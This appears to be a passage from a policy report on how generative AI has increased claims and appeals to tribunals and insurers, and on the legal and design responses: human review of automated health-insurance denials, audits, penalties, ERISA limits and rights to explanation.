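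The commission has fallen behind. Its general manager wrote in an email, later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2026), that staff were processing 57 percent of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90 percent. At the end of January 2026, the commission's members, who decide the cases, had 45 percent more matters on hand than a year earlier, and its staff had 55 percent more.

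Hatcher tried a chatbot himself, telling it that he had just lost his job and asking what he could do. According to Dynamic Business, in under ten minutes the chatbot produced a partly invented account of his dismissal and suggested that he could expect between $15,000 and $40,000 in compensation. He told lawyers that a witness statement would take another minute.

The commission then hired consultants to find out how applicants use AI. They surveyed 408 applicants and 211 people on the other side of cases, and held 18 interviews, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026). About 40 percent of the applicants said they had used generative AI, mostly ChatGPT and mostly the free version. Commission members saw signs of its use by one side or both in 50 to 75 percent of their cases in the six months to March 2026.

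Wolters Kluwer (2026) lists three ways the research found AI increasing the number of applications. Chatbots steer people who can't claim unfair dismissal toward general protections claims. They also make applying less tiring and confusing, so fewer people give up before they file. And they give people a step-by-step plan and an opinion on their chances, which makes applying feel less risky. The last two correspond closely to the learning, compliance and psychological costs that stop patients from appealing.

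### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Hatcher has called AI the only reasonable explanation for most of the growth. Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicts many more claims there too, because AI can now create them for free. In March 2026, the legal scholars Tomlinson and Meers quoted both judges in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* and advised caution. They pointed out that nobody yet knew whether, where, or to what extent AI was responsible. Local causes, such as a new law that changes people's rights, often explain why a court gets busier.

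The commission's research, published that August, answers some of their questions about how AI could lead people to file. The consultants couldn't measure the size of the effect because they surveyed people who had applied, with no comparison group that lacked access to AI.

A rough calculation suggests that AI explains much of the rise but probably not all of it. If 31,000 applications a year is normal, the total of about 53,500 that Hatcher expected included 22,500 extra applications, or 42 percent. About 40 percent of the surveyed applicants admitted using AI. At that level of use, AI could account for the whole rise only if practically none of those applicants would have applied without it, and many surely would have. Hatcher thinks more applicants used AI than admitted it, in which case AI could explain more of the rise.

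The timing also doesn't quite fit AI as the cause. Applications grew fastest in 2023–24, and growth slowed to 10 percent the following year, when more people were presumably using chatbots. Hatcher says it became clear only during 2025 that AI was seriously disrupting the commission's work. He and his colleagues had first suspected that the post-pandemic labor market was responsible, and that or something similar may have contributed to the first jump.

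New laws are another possible cause, since the Labor government elected in 2022 gave the commission more kinds of dispute to handle. But Hatcher says the growth has come from traditional kinds of claim, according to HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*. That makes the new powers an unlikely explanation, although publicity about the reforms could have prompted some people to bring traditional claims.

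The delays also have causes other than AI. A 2020 court ruling forced the commission to hold a separate hearing whenever an employer in a general protections case argued that the worker had not been dismissed, and it had to decide about 1,400 of these disputes between July 2023 and December 2025. The commission also has to cut its budget by about 11 percent.

Other tribunals, including New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority, have reported similar patterns, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026). The number of proceedings brought without a lawyer and assigned to judges in the Federal Court of Australia rose from 477 to 861 in a year, but EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) notes that the court's figures do not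 link the increase to AI.

### Weak claims or suppressed ones?

A surge can mean that people are filing claims they should never have brought, or that people with valid claims are no longer giving up. The Australian research has evidence for the first explanation. Some applicants check what the chatbot tells them and ask it to argue against their case. Others accept whatever it writes, and the consultants found that these people were more likely to bring weak claims, expect too much money and cite cases that don't exist.

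Employers have to answer these claims. One employer reported that workers were contesting nearly ten times as many dismissals as in early 2024, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). Hatcher argues that every hour spent on a hopeless case takes time from someone with a good one. He wants the commission to be "more ruthless" with claims that clearly cannot succeed.

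But tiredness and confusion also used to keep people with good cases from filing. McNamara (2026), in *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?*, mentions a worker who represented himself at the commission, used AI to build his case and won. Tomlinson and Meers suggest that a surge in filings may reveal how hard the justice system was to use before.

Some governments depend on eligible people not claiming benefits. Schmitz and colleagues point out that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on the share of eligible people who claimed in the past. If AI helped the rest to claim, the department would have to find more money even though every claim was valid. A surge of valid claims can be more expensive for a government than a surge of invalid ones, which only take time to refuse.

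The success rate of the additional appeals would help distinguish the two readings. Claimants' success rate at hearings over British disability benefits has held steady despite the surge in new appeals, but most of the cases the tribunal closed in spring 2026 began before the latest surge, so it is too early to conclude that the extra appeals are as strong as the old ones.

In Australia, settlements make it hard to tell how many claims have merit. The Fair Work Commission doesn't decide most general protections disputes over dismissals. It holds a conference to help the two sides settle, and a worker who doesn't settle can go to court. Commission staff and members no longer debate the merits at these conferences. They now ask what each side wants and end the meeting if either side doesn't want to settle. A former vice president of the commission and an employment lawyer complain that this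 puts employers under pressure to pay, according to HRD's *Surging Fair Work claims leave employers at a disadvantage*.

The pressure to settle can hurt both employers and workers. An employer that would spend $20,000 defending against a baseless claim saves money by settling it for $5,000. A worker with a strong claim for $40,000 may accept $15,000 now because a court case would take too long. Both disputes count as resolved, though neither settlement is much evidence of who was right.

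AI can help people explain their complaints, but it can also overload the people who review them. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Harris (2026), its chief operating officer, reports in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* that AI helps some vulnerable people explain complicated experiences clearly. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of replies to the ombudsman's initial assessments appeared to be largely AI-generated. Some were useful, but others took caseworkers a long time to check because they contained invented laws or past decisions.

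The longest submissions Harris describes came from claims management companies and law firms, which can charge consumers significant fees. Some answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages full of errors. Harris doesn't yet consider AI-written complaints a major operational problem for the financial sector.

### Why fees and limits come first

Governments had responded to 56 percent of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected. In 25 percent of all cases they introduced AI tools, in 17 percent they made the service harder or more expensive to use, and in 15 percent they made small changes to its design. Australia considered bringing back fees for requests for government documents, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a public consultation.

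Schmitz and colleagues expect such obstacles to become a default response because governments can introduce them quickly. An agency that already takes payments can raise a fee within weeks, whereas hiring staff requires money and rebuilding a service can require new laws and years of work. Past surges suggest that obstacles reduce demand, so they think an outright collapse of public services is unlikely. They worry more about the effect on poorer people and those who struggle with technology.

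AI has also changed which obstacles work. Hatcher's commission redesigned its forms so that both sides must set out their cases more fully. He conceded that a cynic would say AI is "up to the challenge" of completing them. The cynic has a point, because a demanding form used to discourage people who weren't serious, among others, but now takes a chatbot user a few minutes and everyone else an evening. Extra paperwork could screen out people who don't use AI, regardless of how strong their cases are.

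Fees and limits on the number of claims avoid this weakness but have others. A fee deters people who can't spare the money, and many places forbid fees for welfare applications. A limit per person stops anyone from filing fifty claims, but it doesn't reduce the total when many people file one each. Neither measure prevents someone from submitting 200 pages.

Since October 20, 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the commission has had to disclose it and confirm that they have checked the contents. Checking them with another AI tool doesn't count. If a document breaks these rules, the commission can give it less weight or dismiss the case. The rules should reduce invented citations, but Hall & Wilcox point out that AI has its greatest influence earlier, when people decide whether to bring a claim.

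The Australian government also introduced a bill in June 2026 to address some of the commission's own inefficiencies. Shannon and Rothfield (2026) explain in *Drowning in dismissal claims* that it would remove the separate hearings over whether a dismissal took place and let members decide simpler unfair dismissal cases from the documents if both sides agree. Someone who had brought a hopeless claim could need permission to file another of the same kind. Ending the separate hearings seems the most useful of these changes, because it would save time without discouraging anyone from applying.

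Schmitz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare before a surge arrives by finding out which services are most exposed, determining which responses are legal, and connecting those services to a digital identity system. Such a system can limit the number of claims per person and fill in information the government already has, which would make honest applications easier.

### Insurers' software against hospitals' software

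In American health care, hospitals and insurers deal with each other repeatedly, and both can afford to use AI to respond to the other's. The doctor who asks a chatbot for longer appeal letters is already trying to slow the insurer down by giving it more work. His tactic stops working once the insurer has software to summarize the letters.

Cheaper appeals don't necessarily make the contest cheaper overall. If an appeal costs a hospital $50 to prepare and an insurer $100 to handle, 1,000 appeals a year cost the two of them $150,000. Say AI cuts these costs to $10 and $40. The same 1,000 appeals would now cost $50,000, but the hospital can afford to contest small bills that it used to write off. Once it files more than 3,000 appeals a year, the two sides spend more than they did before they had AI. (These numbers are invented.)

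Whether the extra spending is wasted depends on what the appeals achieve. Some would recover money that the insurer owed. But if the insurer responds to its losses by denying more claims, and the hospital then appeals more denials, the two could spend more and more to move roughly the same amount of money back and forth. Patients would eventually pay for some of this through higher premiums and prices.

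A better result would be for insurers to stop issuing denials they expect to be overturned. In the earlier model, wrongly denying a $400 claim became unprofitable once about 95 percent of people appealed, but this assumed that each appeal cost the insurer $100 to handle. If software cuts that cost to $10, the insurer gains an average of $69 per wrongful denial even when everybody appeals, because reviewers mistakenly uphold one wrongful denial in five. Without a penalty on the insurer, reviewers would have to reverse about 97 percent of wrongful denials to remove the gain. Cheap appeals may therefore do little to discourage wrongful denials if the insurer can answer them just as cheaply and its reviewers make many mistakes.

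Hospitals and insurers could also settle in bulk. If both knew that a hospital wins 60 percent of its appeals over a certain scan, the insurer could pay 60 percent of the value of all the disputed bills, and neither side would have to argue each case. But nobody would find out which scans were justified, and the insurer might keep refusing them. The arrangement also works only after treatment, because an insurer can't settle a request for surgery by approving part of the operation.

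### Who reviews the appeals?

Public bodies have so far mostly automated supporting work and left decisions to people. The Fair Work Commission is developing a tool that checks collective pay agreements for missing information and possible problems before a member considers them, and it may let an AI voice agent take the first call to its helpline. The Commission rules out using generative AI to make decisions under Australia's workplace laws, according to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*. The Financial Ombudsman Service uses AI to help its investigators but says people will continue to make its decisions.

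Most of the government tools that Schmitz and colleagues found are similarly limited. Some group public comments by opinion, and others check for fake medical certificates. Agencies in some countries do let AI handle routine cases alone, but many laws restrict automated decisions, and it is hard to test how well AI performs government work. Private companies such as Meta have gone further.

Even when a person makes the final decision, they may read only a software summary of the case. An applicant's chatbot might turn five facts into twenty pages, which the tribunal's software then reduces to a paragraph. If each program keeps a crucial fact 95 percent of the time, the fact reaches the reviewer in about 90 percent of cases. A form that asked for the five facts would be cheaper and more reliable, and applicants could fill it in without a chatbot.

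Automated review would be safer if institutions let software concede appeals but never reject them, as CVS did with its tool for approving hospital stays. Staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions already concede 19 percent of disability appeals before the hearing. If software helped an institution concede the same share of the 110 daily appeals in the first example, 89 would reach the tribunal, and its backlog would shrink by 11 cases a day instead of growing by 10.

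The software would sometimes pay people who weren't entitled to the money, but the institution would bear the cost of those mistakes and so have good reason to look for them. It would also have to watch for manipulation, because applicants could use chatbots to try different wordings until the software accepted one. Staff could catch some of this by checking a random sample of the appeals the software conceded. People would still have to decide the other appeals, which would probably be the most difficult.

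## Laws and designs that shift the cost back to the decision-maker

Software that concedes strong appeals helps only people who appeal, and institutions can choose not to use it. Lawmakers can go further by making denials more expensive to issue, making appeals less burdensome, having someone correct errors that nobody appeals, or making institutions pay more when they are wrong. American states have mostly tried to make denials more expensive by requiring a medical professional to review them.

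### Human review before a denial

California passed the best-known of these laws in 2024. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing, as Cigna does about PxDx, that its program isn't AI. The law also makes it harder for an insurer to claim that a doctor who signs a batch of denials has decided each one.

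Four other states passed limits on AI denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Seven more laws passed in 2026. RISE, a company that runs insurance conferences, gives their main terms in *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

| State | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | Only a licensed professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and insurers report AI-aided denials every year |
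| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Alabama | October 1, 2026 | Insurers disclose their use of AI and consider each patient's own circumstances |
| Colorado | January 1, 2027 | A qualified professional reviews each medical necessity denial before it goes out |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves each denial |
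| Utah | January 1, 2027 | Reviewers use independent medical judgment, and insurers publish their denial statistics |
| Illinois | January 1, 2028 | A person reviews each decision to pay a claim under a cheaper billing code |

If doctors examined every file, these laws would bring back much of the expense that automation removed. But California's law sets no minimum review time, and a ban on using AI as the "sole basis" for a denial is even weaker, since a doctor who glances at the software's recommendation and agrees has arguably supplied another basis. Regulators could ask for records of which files each reviewer opened and for how long. Keeping these records would cost insurers little, and Cigna already tracked how fast its medical directors worked.

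The laws also miss most denials. Almost all of these laws apply to judgments about medical necessity and don't necessarily cover administrative refusals, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Medical necessity accounts for a small share of denials on the federal marketplace, although that share may include many of the most harmful ones.

Since 2024, federal rules have barred Medicare Advantage plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and have required a health care professional to review each denial based on medical necessity. In the inspector general's June 2024 figures on nursing facilities, insurers overturned 95 percent of the denials that patients appealed, even though the rules were already in force. Some of those reversals probably followed new documents, but insurers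 also chose not to defend many denials that had passed the required review. Medicare considered adding more rules on AI for 2026 but postponed them, RISE reports.

People who intervene in automated decisions can also make them less accurate, according to research cited in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026). This is less of a worry when reviewers see only the cases that software would refuse, because the worst a careless reviewer can do to the patient is uphold the refusal and add a wait.

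### The enforcement record

California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), which regulates most of the state's health plans, does not appear to have announced a penalty for breaking SB 1120's AI provisions. Its enforcement of older rules suggests that fines alone may not change much. In January 2026, the department announced a $15 million fine against Anthem Blue Cross for mishandling members' complaints and appeals (DMHC, 2026). It had already fined the company four times since 2009, for a total of $9.3 million, over similar failures.

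One of those fines, for $3.5 million in 2024, penalized Anthem for 11,670 acknowledgment letters that it sent to complainants late or, in 3,657 cases, never sent, which comes to about $300 a letter. In a later audit, the department found that Anthem had failed to identify complaints consistently in nearly half of the cases it reviewed. Stateline's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results* reports that large insurers can easily absorb state fines. The latest penalty may work better because Anthem must also accept an independent auditor for up to four years.

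Regulators also depend on insurers for information. DMHC fined Blue Shield of California after it failed 121 times between May and December 2024 to answer questions about members' complaints properly and on time. A regulator that struggles to get answers about complaints will find it even harder to learn how software handled members who never complained.

### Federal limits on state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, by the advocacy group National Health Law Program, notes that an executive order can't override those laws by itself but warns that states may weaken their rules anyway to avoid a lawsuit.

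Congress could override state laws. Republicans failed in 2025 to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. A House draft would block state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). McDaniel reported in September 2026 that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do so quickly (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*).

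It is unclear whether any of this would affect the insurance laws. A ban on state rules about developing AI might not cover a rule about who may refuse a patient's surgery, and the administration's framework would let states keep general consumer protections. States could reduce the risk by writing laws that don't mention AI. A statute requiring a doctor to read the file before any medical denial would cover both denials made by software and those doctors sign in batches, and a federal AI law would have less to override.

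Supporters of a federal standard reasonably object that differing state laws force a national insurer to follow a dozen sets of rules. Congress could also protect people in employer plans that states can't regulate. But KFF warns that under the current deregulatory agenda, a national standard could bring lax oversight. Connecticut, acting as an employer, announced AI rules in September for the plans that cover state employees (Golvala, 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*).

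### Reasons a person can use

Better explanations make appeals easier because it takes less work to find out why a claim was denied. SB 1120 requires a denial letter to explain the decision clearly, describe the criteria used and give the clinical reasons. The treating doctor must also receive the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for the decision. A short call could then replace hours of writing, and that professional would take on some of the work of the appeal. One Cigna medical director denied 60,000 claims in a month. If doctors had called about 1 percent of those denials, the director would have had 600 calls to answer.

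In Europe, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects. When a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. An institution can try to avoid the article by having an employee sign off on the automated result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

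Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously and adversely affects them. They can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits and screening job applicants. In health insurance, though, only risk assessment and pricing count as high-risk, so the right probably doesn't cover an ordinary claim denial.

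Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for these uses. A postponement could weaken Article 86 in the meantime, because the right it grants applies only if a system counts as high-risk.

A clear explanation can still be useless in an appeal. Software often explains a refusal with a *counterfactual*, a statement of what would have changed the result, such as that the bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two uses for such statements: *recourse*, or advice on how to get a yes next time, and *contestability*, which it defines as information someone can use to demand that the institution revoke its decision. Recourse assumes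 that the refusal was sound, which a person contesting it disputes.

In one example, software rejects a job applicant named Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. The explanation about experience helps him plan, but only the one about race gives him grounds to contest the rejection. An employer that can choose which explanation to send has an obvious reason to send the one about experience.

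Giving Kenji every relevant counterfactual isn't simple either. A program might reject a woman of color who would still have failed as a white woman or as a man of color, but would have passed as a white man. To rule out discrimination, someone has to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone. With ten characteristics that each have two values, there are 1,023 ways to change one or more of them.

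Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find mistakes in the data. Suppose Colorado's system had told the homeless woman that she would receive more food stamps if she earned $50 less a month. That could have been true, but it would not have shown her that the system had recorded her as housed. She needed to see the data the system had used. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. She could then have entered "homeless" as her living situation in a test, seen the benefit rise, and known what to dispute.

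Some people need an adviser even if the explanation is good. Some states, including Connecticut and Maryland, have public offices that help patients with appeals. The main objection to funding more advisers is expense. If an adviser costs $50 an hour and a case takes three hours, the state spends $150 to dispute a $135 bill. States could instead charge insurers for each case, much as European law makes platforms pay most of the cost of outside disputes. Or they could have advisers look for groups of patients with the same problem.

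### Correcting errors without an appeal

If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes to an independent reviewer automatically. Marketplace patients have to request independent review themselves, and few do. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested automatic review gives Medicare Advantage plans a reason to examine appeals carefully. This may help explain why these plans overturn a larger share of appealed denials than Medicaid managed care or marketplace plans do.

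The explanation is plausible, but company figures show that other factors also affect how often insurers overturn denials. Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, despite the automatic review. UnitedHealth overturned 81 percent in Medicaid managed care, which has no automatic review.

Automatic review also starts too late for most patients, because somebody must first file an internal appeal. At 2024 rates, roughly 90,000 of the 4.1 million denials a year would be upheld on appeal and go to the independent reviewer. Sending every denial to the reviewer would multiply the caseload by about 45. A regulator could start with expensive or urgent denials, such as decisions to end nursing care, where waiting for someone to appeal does the most harm.

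#### Random audits

For smaller claims, checking a sample is more practical. DMHC already does some of this when it surveys health plans, about every three years, by requesting a log of denials and examining some of them, according to California Assembly Committee on Health's *SB 363* (2025). The inspector general's 2022 audit of Medicare Advantage shows that a few hundred files can give a useful error rate.

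An audit would deter wrongful denials more if the insurer had to pay for the estimated number of wrongful denials among all its denials, rather than only those found in the sample. Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials averaging $400, and auditors find that 13 percent of a sample of 250 were wrongful. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 9 and 17 percent. Even at the low end, the insurer would owe $3.6 million, while the audit would cost $75,000 at $300 a file. Medicare already uses samples in this way to recover overpayments from doctors.

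The savings from random checks here far exceed their cost, which was Shavell's objection to them. Deciding who should receive the money is harder, because the sample doesn't identify the other patients whom the insurer wrongly refused. The insurer could review the remaining denials to find those patients, or it could pay into a fund. Insurers would also dispute close medical judgments, so auditors would do best to count only clear violations.

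*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a different incentive for government agencies, called "deference to audit". Courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if it had tested its AI against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would also keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and would need a new public process when an update effectively changed a rule. Since one evaluation can cover many decisions, oversight would cost less per case as the number of cases grew.

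If courts deferred to audits, agencies would have a reason to find errors before anyone complains. But an audit can show good average accuracy and still miss a rule that fails a small group, such as Colorado's faulty rule for patients with breast and cervical cancer. A court that deferred to that audit might turn away the people best placed to expose the mistake. Deference seems safer for the questions an audit tested than for the agency's system as a whole.

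#### Fixing similar cases

When an appeal reveals a fault in a program, the institution could be required to find everyone else the fault affected. Software makes this fairly easy, because an insurer can search the same records it uses to deny claims in bulk. In the 2022 audit, a wrong tax number led one insurer to refuse a $108 bill and may have affected 163 other bills. Few people would appeal the refusal of such a small bill, but the insurer could find all the affected bills with one search and correct them.

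Institutions might concede an appeal without saying why, to avoid having to look further. Australia's welfare department lost hundreds of Robodebt cases without applying the rulings to other people. A duty to fix similar cases would therefore have to cover concessions too, and a regulator would need to see the reasons for them. The duty best suits errors in rules and data, because whether one patient needed ten more days of nursing care usually has little bearing on the next patient's case.

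#### Pausing the decision

Letting people keep a benefit during an appeal reduces the harm from delay and gives the institution a reason to decide quickly. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments. Under SB 1120, insurers that deny care to people on Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, must tell patients how to keep receiving aid while they wait for a hearing. An insurer that decides to stop care already under way must keep covering it until the treating doctor has been told and has agreed on a plan for what comes next.

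Pausing a benefit cut until the appeal is decided can't help new applicants, who have no benefit to keep, and it gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal. If an agency had to keep paying £100 a week for 37 weeks, the recent average length of an appeal at Britain's benefit tribunal, each appeal would cost it £3,700 even if its decision had been right. The agency could demand the money back afterward, but that would leave people who lose in debt. Pausing the collection of an alleged debt, as the Robodebt inquiry recommended, has fewer drawbacks because the government only waits for money it may be owed.

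#### Dropping the requirement

Requiring prior authorization less often can also prevent wrongful denials and save everyone the work of requests and appeals. California's SB 306 will phase out prior authorization for services that insurers nearly always approve, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Newly passed California laws tackle prior authorization, private equity in care*. Some insurers run "gold card" programs that exempt doctors whose requests have a high approval rate, such as 90 percent.

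A high approval rate may partly result from the requirement itself, because doctors may not bother to request treatments they expect an insurer to refuse. Brot and colleagues found that prior authorization cut the use of affected drugs by more than a quarter. An insurer could drop the requirement for a random group of doctors first and see whether unnecessary treatment rises.

### Making errors expensive

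California has considered a bill, SB 363, that would penalize an insurer when more than half of the independent medical reviews of its denials, the state's form of external review, ended in the patient's favor. The rule would apply separately to behavioral care and to other medical care, and only to insurers with at least ten reviews a year. Each reversal above the 50 percent mark would count as a separate violation, with a penalty of at least $25,000 for the first, $50,000 for the second and $500,000 for each one after that.

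In 2023, patients got the treatment they wanted in about 72 percent of the 2,838 cases handled through DMHC. At that rate, an insurer with 100 reviews would lose 72. Under the bill, it would have 22 violations and owe at least $10 million, or about $140,000 per reversal. The state Senate passed the bill 29 to 8, but an Assembly committee held it back on August 13, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 363* (2025).

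Insurers' associations object that qualified doctors can reasonably disagree about what a patient needs, and that the bill would punish insurers for honest differences of opinion. Using the overturn rate as the test could also penalize an insurer that makes few errors and spare one that makes many. For example, one insurer might issue 1,000 denials, of which 20 are wrongful. If 15 of those 20 patients request a review and win, and 5 patients with weak cases lose, the insurer has a 75 percent overturn rate and owes a heavy fine. A second insurer that wrongfully denies 500 of its 1,000 patients pays nothing if it discourages them so well that only eight seek review. The error rate from a random audit would be a fairer basis for fines.

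Interest on late payments is easier to justify but does little by itself. Even at 15 percent a year, an insurer that pays a $400 claim six months late owes only $30 extra. Interest also doesn't help a patient who gave up on the treatment, because the insurer never has a bill to pay.

A penalty may work better if the claimant receives it. In the earlier model, an appeal cost $60 and the claimant had an even chance of winning, so only claims above $120 were worth contesting. If a winner also received $100 from the insurer, any claim above $20 would be worth contesting. The payment would raise both the appeal rate and the insurer's cost of losing, whereas a fine paid to the state affects only the cost of losing. It would encourage weak appeals less than strong ones, because a claimant with a 10 percent chance of winning would gain only $10 from it on average. Larger payments could bring many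 more claims, and companies might start collecting cases for a share of the money.

Making the loser pay legal fees has a similar effect for people who need a lawyer. It matters little in the many disputes that never involve a lawyer, unless the payment also covers the hours someone spent on the appeal.

### Why employer plans usually owe little more than the benefit

About 156 million Americans get health coverage through an employer, according to Stateline. A 1974 federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), governs most private employers' plans. Someone whose plan wrongly denies a claim can sue for the benefit, and a judge may add interest and the costs of the lawsuit. ERISA generally doesn't provide punitive damages or compensation for pain, worsened health or lost wages.

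State law often allows such damages when an insurer acts in bad faith, but ERISA overrides those claims too. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). Juan Davila's plan refused to pay for the arthritis drug his doctor prescribed, so he took another one and, by his account, had a reaction that put him in the hospital. He could not sue under Texas law for that injury. The Court noted that he could have bought the prescribed drug himself and asked the plan to repay him, but only patients who have the money can do that.

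In the model's terms, the penalty for losing is therefore close to zero. An insurer or employer that wrongly refuses a $70,000 treatment may have to pay $70,000 if the patient sues and wins. If the patient goes without the treatment until it is too late to help, the insurer or employer may owe nothing. Defenders of these limits usually argue that employers don't have to offer health coverage and might offer less if each mistake could lead to a large verdict.

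State laws on human review often don't protect workers with employer coverage. States can regulate the insurance policies that some employers buy, but ERISA exempts *self-insured* plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, from most state insurance law. KFF reports that most covered workers are in self-insured plans.

Federal law requires employer plans to review claims fully and fairly, and requires those who run the plans to act in members' interest. The Labor Department accused a large administrator of employer plans of breaching these duties by denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity in each case. The company settled and set up a fund to compensate members. But KFF finds that regulators have rarely applied the duty to act in members' interest to health plans, and that members who sued their employers over it have so far failed.

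Insurers face more risk outside employer plans. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers for policyholders argue that software designed to optimize payouts could be evidence of bad faith, and they advise clients to demand its training data. These lawyers have an interest in such lawsuits, but their argument is sensible because a record of the savings the software was designed to produce could show the company's intent.

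The law professor Jennifer Oliva has proposed that states get around ERISA by regulating denial software as a product, much as the federal government regulates risky medical devices. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) explains that a vendor would have to prove its software works before selling it, monitor it afterward, and disclose enough for patients to appeal. People could sue over violations. Because the duties would fall on vendors instead of health plans, the same rules would cover a program whether an employer or a Medicare Advantage plan used it.

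Testing is a large upfront expense that adds almost nothing to the cost of each later denial, so it wouldn't discourage an insurer from using approved software heavily. But it could keep a faulty program from reaching thousands of patients. Oliva concedes that courts might still find that ERISA overrides the law for self-insured plans, but she considers her approach more defensible than the alternatives. The law would also be harder to apply to insurers that build or own their tools, such as Cigna and UnitedHealth, because a state would have to treat them as vendors without appearing to regulate their health plans.

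### Whether people want appeals only to correct errors

If audits and better software removed most mistakes, people might have less use for a right to appeal. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea in an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each person saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and, from each pair, chose the one they would rather be judged by. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, what rights applicants had, and whether 10, 20 or 30 percent of qualified applicants were wrongly rejected.

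| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI makes suggestions, instead of AI deciding alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 percent | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants who pass an AI screen, instead of AI deciding alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human from the start | 12.9 |
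| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

The value applicants placed on an appeal hardly changed with the system's error rate, and the data ruled out a shift of more than three percentage points in either direction. The same was roughly true of the option to choose a human and the bias audit. If applicants valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, they should have valued it more in the less accurate systems, since it could help up to 30 of every 100 qualified applicants at the highest error rate and only 10 at the lowest. This suggests that people want a right to appeal partly for other reasons, such as being treated with respect or having some control.

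Participants may instead have assumed that a company with a bad system would also run bad appeals, or that a company offering appeals was more accurate than the description claimed. They may also not have thought carefully about error rates. They only slightly preferred a human who sees every application to one who sees only those that pass the AI screen, and this preference didn't grow with the error rate, even though the second human never sees the people the AI wrongly rejects.

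The appeals in the experiment were also free and took no effort, unlike those that patients and benefit claimants face. Still, the low value people placed on audits is a reason for lawmakers to be cautious about offering them as a substitute for appeals. New York City requires a bias audit for certain hiring tools, and employers must tell applicants how to request an alternative process but don't have to provide one. Wang and colleagues want to know whether the pattern holds for people who can't apply elsewhere, including most welfare recipients and many patients.
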